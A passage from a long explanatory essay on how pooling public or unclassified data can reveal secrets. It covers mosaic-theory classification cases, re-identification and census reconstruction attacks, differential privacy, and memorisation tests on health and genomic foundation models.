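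Quist suspected that the military's practice of classifying each paragraph of a document separately made the standard harder to meet, because it led officials to overlook connections between paragraphs. They then had to correct the error by classifying the whole document as a compilation. Approving datasets one at a time can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale.

His distinction between clerks and experts does not settle which of them a training run resembles. The case for the clerk is that a training program repeats the same steps for every record (predict, compare, adjust) and takes no new measurements. This view is supported by a theorem from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, which states that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about something else. Two coins hold 1 bit of information about the secret number, and a program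 that compares them still has 1 bit. On this view, if a model reveals a secret, the secret was already in the sources, and a reviewer should restrict one of them.

But the theorem applies to experts as well. A chemist who draws a conclusion from a hundred papers adds no information to them, but she does the work of extracting it, which is the sort of contribution Quist counted as substantive. Training can do similar work. The tide model learns which features of a coastline matter and gives a figure for a harbour that is in none of the records. A foundation model also uses what it learned from earlier data, much as an expert uses an education, and its developers choose and clean the data as a handbook's editors do. On this view, a model can be secret even though every source stays open, so a reviewer has to examine the model itself.

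The right comparison depends on the model. One that only repeats or matches records is close to a clerk's index, while one that makes good predictions about cases outside its data is closer to an expert's review. Scientific foundation models are built for prediction, so the expert comparison usually suits them better. The comparison doesn't matter under Section 1.7(e), because the test is whether the compiled information reveals something new, regardless of who or what compiled it.

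The section's "association or relationship" test is less useful for dangerous capabilities. The bread model from the first section can adapt recipes to unfamiliar flour, but it doesn't obviously reveal a relationship between the recipes and the flour table. Trade secret law may be a better guide, because it describes interactions between parts fairly well. Quist explained that a process made entirely of publicly known parts can be a trade secret if the parts work together in a unique way that gives its owner an advantage. He used this to support his own rule, reasoning that the owner must have added some insight.

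If a company trains its own model on public data, the order would not normally apply, because the government didn't commission the model and doesn't own or control it. Secret nuclear information, however, comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The order could apply to a model that a laboratory trains for the Genesis Mission, because that work is done for the government.

### Compilations in court

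American courts have mostly considered compilations in cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Its Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified information. But the best-known statement of the mosaic idea comes from a lawsuit over government surveillance, *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). The appeals court in Washington wrote that modern intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger adventures, as Quist's chapter records.

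*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) tested the idea with a newspaper reporter's request for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, and the trial judge ordered their release. He reasoned that 168 people could each ask for one unit's ratings and get the whole set anyway. The Army replied that it would have noticed such a scheme early and stopped it.

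The appeals court sided with the Army, accepting that the full set of ratings could be secret. According to a Department of Justice summary of the decision, the Army's sworn statements deserved "the utmost deference". The Army had also changed its regulation, right after it first refused the reporter, to make a single unit's ratings Confidential. This was Quist's remedy, and it removed the need to argue about whether the collection was secret.

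The courts also considered the Pentagon's bulletins of research reports twice, with different results. The Pentagon had published indexes of report titles for years before it decided that the titles together revealed the direction of military research. In 1976 a judge ordered it to release all the unclassified entries, which in practice meant the whole document. In a later dispute over the bulletins, *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (Becker, 1987), the appeals court accepted that a compilation could be secret, but it sent the case back so that the trial judge could establish some facts. One was whether many of the same entries already appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries, which is a factual test of Quist's futility argument. The trial judge still refused to order the bulletins' release.

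*Halperin v. National Security Council*, a 1978 federal trial court decision, shows how little a compiler may have to add to unclassified facts to make the collection secret. Morton Halperin had asked for a list of the titles of presidential policy studies. The council refused to list even the unclassified titles, because their dates and sequence would show foreign analysts what worried the White House and when. The judge agreed, but left open a future request for the titles in scrambled order. Quist considered the dates a substantive addition, although adding them was clerical work.

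### Claims that nobody can test

David Pozen, then a law student, published an influential criticism of these cases in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio interview that year, he accepted that innocent facts can become dangerous in combination, but he worried that the argument has no natural limit. Almost any fact might help some unknown adversary in some unknown way, and a person who wants the information can hardly prove otherwise. He thought this would tempt agencies to use the argument when their other reasons for secrecy were weak.

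Pozen's most striking example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, which arose after the attacks of September 2001. The government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public and press, arguing that terrorists might piece together what they heard. The court allowed this without requiring the government to justify closing each hearing. In paraphrasing the government's case, the court said that it could not see the mosaic itself. Pozen asked why judges should be less able to see it than anyone else.

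In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) distinguishes between two uses of the theory. It is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but disputed as an argument for keeping a particular thing secret.

The government replies that judges are badly placed to check. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, officials can see "the whole picture" while a judge sees only a few pieces. Any prediction of harm is partly speculative, so courts generally ask only whether an agency's explanation is "logical" and "plausible". The guide cites a 2017 case in which the government withheld printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials. The court accepted that releasing them could reveal secrets that were not evident from the documents in isolation. This is believable because, although any subscriber can read Westlaw, a list of the pages that government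 lawyers chose to print may show what they were working on.

Pozen agreed that judges should defer to expertise, but he also wanted them to examine each claim. By his count, the government had lost only one mosaic argument under the act by 2005. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The FBI argued that adversaries could adapt once they knew how often it used these warrants. The judge considered how that would work, found the argument too weak, and ordered the statistics released.

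Courts have sometimes made agencies narrow their claims too. The FBI once had a policy of withholding all its records from the previous 25 years about how it had handled requests for investigative files. The federal trial court in Washington rejected that policy, and the FBI replaced it with a more targeted one, as the court recounts in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017).

Some evidence suggests that courts defer too much. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) examined rulings on Exemption 1 and found that courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time even when its submissions were substandard. The quality of the submission had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The figure doesn't measure how often mosaic claims are wrong, because it covers secrecy claims in general and because an agency can explain a legitimate secret poorly. But agencies have little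 reason to write good explanations if bad ones succeed about as often.

Perlin would require the government to report a probability with each claim. For mosaic claims, this would at least replace "an adversary might" with a number that someone could challenge, though the number would still be a guess when the analyst assembling the mosaic is hypothetical. Claims about a trained model are easier to test, because officials who fear that it will reveal a particular fact can prompt it many times, in many ways, and count how often it does. This would not settle every dispute, since a more skilful user may still extract a fact that the test did not, but it would be better evidence than the judges in *Taylor* had.

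In 2008, well before the current AI models, the US Navy told its officials to consider classifying compilations when they updated their guides, because of the large volume of data on its networks. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that published the instructions, warned that classification by compilation "lends itself to misuse" because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. Both concerns apply to training pools, which can contain far more combinations than an official could check. That is a reason to take the hazard seriously, but officials could also use it as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

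### Official guidance on AI

Recent official guidance on AI is mostly about keeping secrets out of unapproved systems. The Information Security Oversight Office oversees classification across the US government. Its *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (March 2026) forbids employees to enter classified or controlled information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or otherwise outside approved environments. The notice distinguishes between systems that keep learning from their users and systems that stay fixed after release, and it advises agencies to bring their technology and classification staff together before allowing sensitive information on either kind.

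These are sensible precautions against putting a secret into a model, but the notice contains no instructions for cases where developers put in only unclassified data and the model produces a secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026), a September update on controlled unclassified information, lists AI among the reasons for agencies to share such information properly. It covers marking, staff training, contracts and storage, but not what happens when agencies combine what they share. Officials therefore have to rely on the general wording of section 1.7(e) to determine whether a model's weights count as a compilation.

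The Pentagon has worked on its own guidance. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* reports that Task Force Lima, the military's generative AI study group, had to produce such a guide before it could finish its work. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data inside accredited data centres. Until then, models could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. The companies would start with unclassified data to test the models' performance, so the Pentagon may have to decide whether a model trained on unclassified files is secret before companies train one on classified files.

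## How privacy losses add up when datasets are combined

A statistical agency exists to publish data, so it cannot fall back on publishing nothing, as classification officers can. In the United States, the Census Act also makes it a crime to publish data that identify what a particular person or business reported. Statisticians call the methods for publishing data while protecting the people counted *statistical disclosure control*. Researchers have openly attacked these methods for decades and counted the results, so statisticians can draw on measurements of how much a second source reveals, which the judges in the secrecy cases lacked.

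### Names, ranges and blanks

The simplest precaution is to remove names and addresses. Agencies also *coarsen* data by making them less precise. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* gives the examples of rounding, merging small areas into larger ones, and replacing exact counts with ranges. An agency can also *suppress* a figure by leaving it blank, usually because the count is so small that it identifies someone.

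Even when two publishers each follow sensible rules, combining their data can reveal a count that one of them withheld. For example, a gardening club in which each member grows one prize vegetable might report 14 leek growers and 9 marrow growers, but withhold the number of pumpkin growers because it is small. If the county yearbook lists 24 members for the club, a reader can subtract to find that exactly one person grows pumpkins.

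Coarsening can fail in a similar way. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes an invented county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing any firm's staff numbers would break the law, so the agency publishes only totals for pairs of firms. With made-up numbers, the tables might look like this:

| Pair of firms | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
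| Both firms in South Bend | 15 |
| Both breweries | 20 |
| Both bottling companies | 12 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 19 |

Without the ownership total, North Bend's brewery could have anywhere from 6 to 16 employees. If it has *a* employees, South Bend's brewery has 20 − *a* and South Bend's bottler has *a* − 5. The two publicly owned firms then have 2*a* − 5 employees in total. The ownership total is 19, so *a* is 12. Subtraction gives the number of employees at each of the other three firms.

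In Dwork's example, one agency publishes all five totals, so it could check them against each other. If a financial regulator published the ownership total instead, neither agency would find anything wrong in its own tables.

### A governor's hospital records

The best-known case in which removing names failed to protect privacy happened in Massachusetts in the 1990s. The state's Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for public employees, held medical records on about 135,000 employees and relatives. It believed the records were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. But each record still contained the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.

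Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paid $20 for the list of registered voters in Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. The list gave each voter's name, birth date, sex and ZIP code. The medical records contained the same three facts without the names. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) recounts that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney could therefore pick out the governor's medical records.

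Most people would have been vulnerable to this simplest form of linkage. Using 1990 census summaries, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex were probably enough to single out 216 million of the country's 248 million people, or 87%.

The Weld case is slightly weaker proof than its fame suggests. A voter list leaves out everyone who hasn't registered, so even if only one person on the list matches a record, someone else in the ZIP code may match it too. News coverage of Weld's hospital stay also made his record easier to confirm. For an ordinary patient, an attacker would often have found a likely match but had no way to confirm it. Still, Sweeney had to think of using the voter list herself, a step that AI agents may now take without being asked.

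Sweeney saw the same weakness in government secrecy. She noted that when the Departments of Defense and Energy declassified different parts of a joint project, a reader could reconstruct the entire original from the two releases.

### Hiding in a group

Sweeney's remedy was to make every record look like several others. The data holder first identifies the *quasi-identifiers*, the fields that outsiders might also find elsewhere, such as age and ZIP code. A release is *k-anonymous* if each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on all those fields. To reach *k* = 4, a hospital might change "28" to "under 30" and cut the last two digits off the ZIP code, so that each patient's record matches at least three others on those fields.

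The method requires the data holder to know what information outsiders have. Sweeney admitted that this is not always possible, and she aimed mainly to stop known attacks.

K-anonymity can fail even in a single release. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out that if all four patients in a group have the same illness, an attacker can learn a patient's illness without knowing which record is theirs. The more serious problem for pooled data arises when two organisations publish k-anonymous data about some of the same people.

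Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals in one city. An employer knows that Alice is 28, knows her ZIP code, and knows that she has visited both hospitals. Each hospital has hidden her in a group:

| Release | Diagnoses in the records that could be Alice's |
|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (*k* = 4) | Heart disease, viral infection, viral infection, AIDS |
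| Hospital 2 (*k* = 6) | Tuberculosis, tuberculosis, cancer, cancer, flu, AIDS |

AIDS is the only diagnosis on both lists, so the employer learns why she went. The employer does this just by comparing two groups, each of which satisfied its hospital's privacy rule, without matching one record to another.

Ganta and colleagues measured how often this happens with real records. From each of two census databases, they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common. They made each sample k-anonymous separately, treating occupation as the secret and leaving it unaltered. With *k* = 5, comparing the groups in the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for more than 60% of the shared people in the first database and about 95% in the second.

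The results differed too much between the two databases for either figure to be quoted as typical. One database listed 14 occupations and the other 247, and two groups are less likely to share a wrong answer by chance when there are many possible answers. Medical diagnoses, which also number in the hundreds, may therefore be more exposed than broad job categories. However, the experiment assumed that an attacker could always find the right group. For one of the anonymisation methods, a simple rule for finding it worked only about 70% of the time.

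Adding a third and fourth release exposed many more people when *k* was small but few more when it was large. Larger groups therefore help protect privacy, but they make the data less detailed. Two stricter versions of k-anonymity, which control the mix of sensitive values within each group, failed the same test because two varied groups may still have only one sensitive value in common.

### Inferring a deleted gene

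K-anonymity at least starts from a list of dangerous fields. Genetic data are harder to protect because the fields are so closely related.

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, made his own genome public in 2007. He withheld one gene, APOE, because a version of it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. According to Proto (2017), a medical magazine, specialists soon realised they could deduce from genetic markers outside the deleted segment whether he carried that version. Watson then asked for a wider stretch to be made private.

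The deduction works because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so particular variants near each other usually occur together. Experts learned which neighbouring variants go with which version of APOE by studying other people, and could use that knowledge to infer Watson's deleted field from his remaining DNA. Training a model mostly consists of learning which features of the data occur together, so a trained model can reveal a field that its developers removed.

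In most families, a surname and a Y chromosome both pass from father to son. *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference* (2013) reports that researchers used this link to recover surnames from supposedly anonymous genomes by consulting free databases where amateur genealogists record their own genetic markers. Adding a person's age and home state could then narrow the search to an individual. Scientific American reported that the team began with 32 men's genomes from a public research collection and identified about 50 people.

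In this case, the research volunteers had not supplied the second source. A distant cousin interested in family history could have exposed them by contributing to it, possibly years after the volunteers gave their DNA.

How well the method would work elsewhere is uncertain. In *Challenges in Genomic Privacy*, Shariati Samani, Elliot and Brass examined it for the British population and judged the findings "much less clear cut" than the original paper's high profile implied. But even if the method identifies only some volunteers, a reviewer can't clear a genetic dataset just by checking for names and deleting the worrying genes.

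### A limit that survives combination

In each of these cases, the data holder would have needed to know what other information an attacker had. Sushil Jajodia raised the same difficulty about secure databases. Differential privacy, which Dwork helped invent, avoids this problem because it limits how much any one person's data can affect the results, regardless of what outsiders know.

The definition compares two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A method of publishing is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *S*,

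Pr(result is in *S*, using database 1) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result is in *S*, using database 2)

The number e is about 2.718, and the data holder chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy, but if ε were 0, the results would not depend on anyone's record and would be useless.

The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose a village wants to publish how many residents own a dog, with ε = 0.5. It can add noise that moves the figure up or down by 2 on average, so a true count of 57 might appear as 55 or 60. One resident can change the true count by at most 1, and the noise mostly hides a change that small.

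The definition also limits what an attacker can learn. Someone who wonders whether a particular person is in the data starts with some odds, and should update them like this:

new odds = old odds × Pr(result if the person is in the data) ÷ Pr(result if not)

Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. The attacker's odds that the person is in the dataset can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε, no matter what else the attacker knows.

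When two releases have independent noise, the probability of seeing both results is the product of their separate probabilities. The caps multiply too, and since e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1, the ε values add. This rule is called *basic composition*.

An attacker who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a certain neighbour is in a dataset starts with odds of 1 to 99. One release at ε = 0.5 can multiply those odds by at most 1.65, which would raise the probability to about 1.6%. Ten such releases have a total ε of 5 and can multiply the original odds by as much as 148, which would raise the probability to about 60%.

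| Releases at ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Odds rise by a factor of at most | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 11% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A reviewer who would tolerate a probability of 10% could approve each of these releases separately, but the fifth would push the combined probability over that limit. These figures are upper bounds, and an attacker will usually learn less. The risk is still real, particularly if the releases all answer the same question. For example, averaging ten noisy counts of the village's dog owners will cut the typical error to about a third of that of a single count.

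Ganta and colleagues stress that data holders can each design a differentially private release without knowing about the others, and the combined guarantee still holds. K-anonymity may provide no combined guarantee.

Someone has to add up the privacy losses across datasets. If ten agencies each choose ε = 0.5, a patient who is in all ten datasets has a total ε of up to 5, but no agency has decided that 5 is acceptable, and none can see that the patient is in all ten. The developer who combines the datasets is better placed to calculate the total, provided that every contributor reports its ε. The total also leaves out sources that their owners published without noise. Differential privacy limits only what its own releases add to what those sources already reveal.

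Differential privacy also gives weaker protection to facts that many records share. The cap for a family of four is e^(4ε), because four records can change together. A fact that shows up in thousands of records, such as a regional pattern of illness, gets almost no protection, so differential privacy for individual patients wouldn't necessarily hide a secret about a place or a programme.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

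US Census Bureau staff and their collaborators ran the largest test of how published tables combine. After the 2010 census, the bureau published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Many described single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. The main protection was *swapping*, in which the bureau exchanged the locations of some households before it made the tables. Unusual households were more likely to be swapped.

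The bureau was much stricter about individual records, because it assumed that tables are safer than the records behind them. It released only a 10% sample of the records and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from published census tables. Each published count can be treated as an equation about the unknown records. The team used 34 of the table sets and had a computer search for records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity that fitted all the counts at once. For a block with one resident, this is easy to do by hand, because one table gives the person's race, another the sex and age band, and a third whether the person is Hispanic. Together they give a description "that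 was present in none of the tables alone".

In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set of records fitted the tables, so an attacker could be certain that the rebuilt records were correct without seeing any confidential data. These blocks were mostly small, and together they contained 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. For most adults, the rebuilt records gave age only to within a band of up to five years.

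An earlier version of the experiment used 32 of the same table sets and found a single solution for 65% of blocks, which held 83 million people. The two table sets added later, both about race, determined the records of another 14 million. Those tables would have looked harmless to anyone who reviewed them separately, since they contained only counts.

To attach names to the rebuilt records, the team linked them to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, which the bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011 to help evaluate the census. The team then made 166 million inferences about named people's race and ethnicity. It checked them against the confidential census answers and found that 68 million, or 41%, were right. When the team replaced the commercial lists with accurate data from the census itself, the attack got 208 million right, or 78%.

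### How much the experiment proved

Critics have disputed these results since the bureau first announced them. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and that each would attach different identities to the records, so an attacker could not know which was right.

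Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much the possible solutions can differ. In 70% of blocks, there is only one solution, apart from exact ages. Nationwide, at most 20% of rebuilt records could differ from the file that the bureau used to make its tables. This is possible even when the number of solutions is enormous. A crossword with 30 squares that could each hold either of two letters has more than a billion solutions, but they all agree on the rest of the grid. Muralidhar's objection still partly applies to the larger blocks, where most Americans live.

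The demographer Steven Ruggles objects instead that the experiment "does not perform much better than a roll of the dice". Many blocks are so uniform that anyone could guess a resident's race. This holds in the team's own figures for the country as a whole, but not for people who differ from their neighbours. The right-hand column below covers residents of the exactly rebuilt blocks who did not share their block's most common race and ethnicity and were the only person there of their sex and age band.

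| Method, using the commercial lists | Correct, everyone | Correct, unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41% | 95% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 46% | 3% |
| Guess at random in proportion to the block's mix | 40% | 21% |

Overall, guessing the most common answer beat the attack. One test of whether the attack disclosed anything about a person is whether an outsider could have inferred the same thing if she had never filled in the form. In one West Virginia county, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white, so an outsider who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, whether or not she answered the census. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by privacy researchers to another critical paper, takes its title from this point. But if the only Asian resident of a block had not answered, the block's tables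 would contain no Asian residents, so an attacker who correctly identifies her race from the tables must have got it from her answer.

The same reasoning weakens another objection. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* found that people could infer race and ethnicity at least as precisely from data that the US Census Bureau had protected with noise. Noise is meant to preserve general patterns, not to prevent every correct guess, so guesses based on those patterns should still work.

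The attack exposed fewer people than the paper's summary suggests. The summary refers to 3.4 million vulnerable people and 95% accuracy, but with the accurate lists, the attack could link only 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record, and it correctly inferred confidential answers for 2.3 million. With the commercial lists that an outsider could have bought, it was correct for 560,000. Both totals are large, but each is under 1% of the population.

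The experiment also tested only race and ethnicity, which neighbours can often see. Abowd and colleagues chose them as an illustration and argue that a bigger attack could reveal that a child was adopted or that a household had more people than its lease allowed. This is plausible because the bureau also published tables about households, but the researchers did not try it.

In the most recent work, the two sides seem to disagree more about the remedy than about the risk. In *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata*, Ruggles (2025) accepts that the bureau has "valid concerns" about confidentiality as computers improve and companies collect more data, but he objects to replacing the public records from another survey with entirely artificial ones.

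For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau chose differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for the unusual residents fell from 95% to 22%, about as accurate as guessing in proportion to the block's mix. Swapping half of all households reduced the accuracy only to 76%.

That is strong evidence that the system stops this attack, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee a low rate of reconstruction. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) explains that it limits how much difference one person's record makes, not the share of records an attacker can rebuild. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) examines whether the swapping in 2010 was already differentially private, or close to it. If it was, a reviewer learns little from the label "differentially private" without the value of ε and a list of the figures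 that the agency left exact.

### The ban on noise

Noise makes published figures less accurate, and the relative error is largest for small populations, as Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* notes. On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned noise from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order requires the agencies to use coarsening wherever they can and suppression only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

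The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had been about to start adding noise to its statistics. It now says that aggregation and rounding let it publish more data while protecting companies. That may be true of its business statistics, where it can choose fairly broad categories. But exact totals made the brewery calculation possible, and Dwork and six co-signers, including Abowd, used that example to oppose the order. They expect the order to lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both.

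Rounding would blur the brewery totals, but unlike calibrated noise, it sets no general limit on what someone can infer from many tables together. The agencies would have to look for dangerous combinations themselves, including those involving other organisations' data. In August the Census Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use the data, attributed the delay to the order, which had forced the bureau to rework its protections.

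## What a model trained on pooled health records can reveal about people

A model's answers depend on what people ask, so its developer cannot check them all in advance the way a statistical agency can check every table before publishing it.

Suppose a town's library and its optician let a university link their records, so that each line shows what one resident borrows and how well they see. The university then trains a model on these lines. If someone types in the first half of a resident's line, the model might complete it word for word, which is called *memorization*.

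*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. It is possible because models usually make smaller errors on records they have trained on. How much it matters depends on the data. If everyone in a dataset was a patient at an addiction clinic, learning that someone's record is in it reveals that they were a patient there. Pooling can reduce this risk, since being in a dataset that covers a whole country reveals almost nothing.

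The model can also predict a sensitive trait from harmless facts. It may learn that people who switch to large-print books often have failing eyesight, then apply this link to someone new who has a library card but has never seen the optician. The model could not have learned the link from either source alone, because the library's records don't cover eyesight and the optician's don't cover books.

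### Is a prediction a disclosure?

There is a good argument that the newcomer has lost no privacy. One test in the census dispute was whether an outsider could have inferred the same thing about a woman who had never filled in the form. The newcomer is in the same position, because she never filled in anything. The optician broke no promise to her, and she has no record to delete. Doctors make the same kind of inference whenever they apply published research to a new patient, so if this violates privacy, most useful medical research leads to privacy violations.

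But the newcomer may not care how her employer found out about her eyesight. James Watson's withheld gene is a difficult case for the strict view. Most people would say that specialists exposed his secret when they inferred it, even though the gene was never in the data.

A data holder can keep its promise to everyone in its records while its model still reveals a protected fact about somebody else. Whether the model does so depends on how much the prediction changes what the user believes. If 12% of patients have depression and the model estimates a 12% chance for everyone, it reveals nothing about any individual. If it estimates a 70% chance for one person, and such predictions are usually right, that is a disclosure in any ordinary sense. Protecting the people in the records doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to control who can ask about whom, or leave out one of the sources that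 make the prediction possible.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has predicted a diagnosis or memorized it. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in that case, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee just because that patient's training record mentioned the disease.

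### Tests on hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each record is a sequence of codes for items such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The team gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes for a sensitive condition, and measured how well it predicted that condition. The scores below are the chance that the model rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

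| Information given to the model | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

With 50 codes, the model flagged 202 patients as likely to have one of the mental health conditions. Of these, 72% had one, compared with 6% of all patients. The model missed almost nine in ten of the patients who had a condition. Its predictions are revealing for the few patients it flagged, but making them requires already having a good part of each patient's medical record.

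These scores don't show whether the model had memorized patients' records or inferred their conditions, so the team looked at individual cases. In one, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency department visit. The team counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue. That seems debatable, since a doctor might also wonder about alcohol after several falls. A separate membership test on 10,000 records found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

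The clearest way to separate memorisation from prediction is to compare the model's outputs for patients in its training data with its outputs for similar patients outside it. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, did this with a model they trained on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, then counted how often its continuations included a diagnosis of depression.

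| Patients | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Depression appeared somewhat more often in the model's continuations for patients who had it, but training on a patient's record made no detectable difference. The test used only 300 patients in each group, so it could have missed a gap of one or two percentage points. It could also have missed diagnoses that came later in a record than the continuations reached.

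A second test was more sensitive. The team trained another copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so any success above chance must come from memorization. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for other patients. To check that the test could detect strong memorization, the team deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it scored 1.000. The full-size model showed only slight memorization, too weak to reveal any particular patient's label reliably.

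This evidence is reassuring, but it covers only one model, with about 50 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than many foundation models have. Researchers have found that larger language models memorize more.

### Tests on DNA

The results for genomic models are less reassuring. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on small sets of 1,000 DNA sequences, into which they had planted 100 random sequences. They measured how many of the planted sequences each model could complete. The largest model, Evo, completed all of them when fine-tuned on any of the three sets of real DNA, even those it had seen only once. DNABERT-2 completed about 12–15%, regardless of how often they appeared. The membership tests scored between 0.70 and 0.79, well above guessing but far from reliable.

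This DNA was computer-generated or came from a bacterium, yeast and a standard set of sequences from several species. None of it came from a group of patients, so the study shows that these models can memorize but doesn't measure the danger to people in a medical study.

The amount of data may explain much of the difference from the hospital tests. Nemecek and colleagues review earlier research in which membership tests barely beat guessing on language models trained on very large collections, while models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets stayed vulnerable. If the same holds for pooled scientific data, the people most exposed may be those in the last and smallest source. A hospital that fine-tunes a foundation model on 1,000 patients with a rare disease should test the finished model, even if the foundation model passed every test.

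Repetition could also make pooling more dangerous. The simplest model in the study completed only 8–12% of the planted sequences that appeared once, but 88–100% of those that appeared 20 times. A hospital, an insurer and a disease registry may each hold one record of the same patient's operation. Even if each removes duplicates from its own data, the pool will contain three accounts of the operation. That would be a form of accumulation, but the effect might be much weaker than in the study, because the planted copies were identical and real records of one event differ in their details.

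In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized DNA that nobody had planted. They tested a released version of Evo 2, a newer model trained on public DNA from all domains of life. Of 888 groups of similar outputs, 85 matched a stretch of training data at least 500 letters long. But related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model can match one sequence because it learned from a relative. Stricter matching left 22 cases, and excluding cases with close relatives in the comparison data left 11, or four under a tougher rule. The sequences came from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry, so they revealed nothing about any person.

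None of these four studies compared a model trained on several sources with models trained on each source alone. The hospital models were trained on a single collection, and Evo 2, which Mao and colleagues studied, was trained on a large pool. The studies show that models sometimes memorize training data, but not whether pooling makes this more or less common.

### Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London have trained a model, Foresight, on the health records of almost everyone in England. It predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. An earlier version used 1.5 million records from London, according to ZME Science, while the national version used eight national datasets. NHS England (2025) reports that these contain more than 10 billion events for 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. The developers also hoped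 to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

The records had no names attached, and both the records and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure computing environment, according to the May announcement of the model by NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the project. Results could leave that environment only after staff had checked them.

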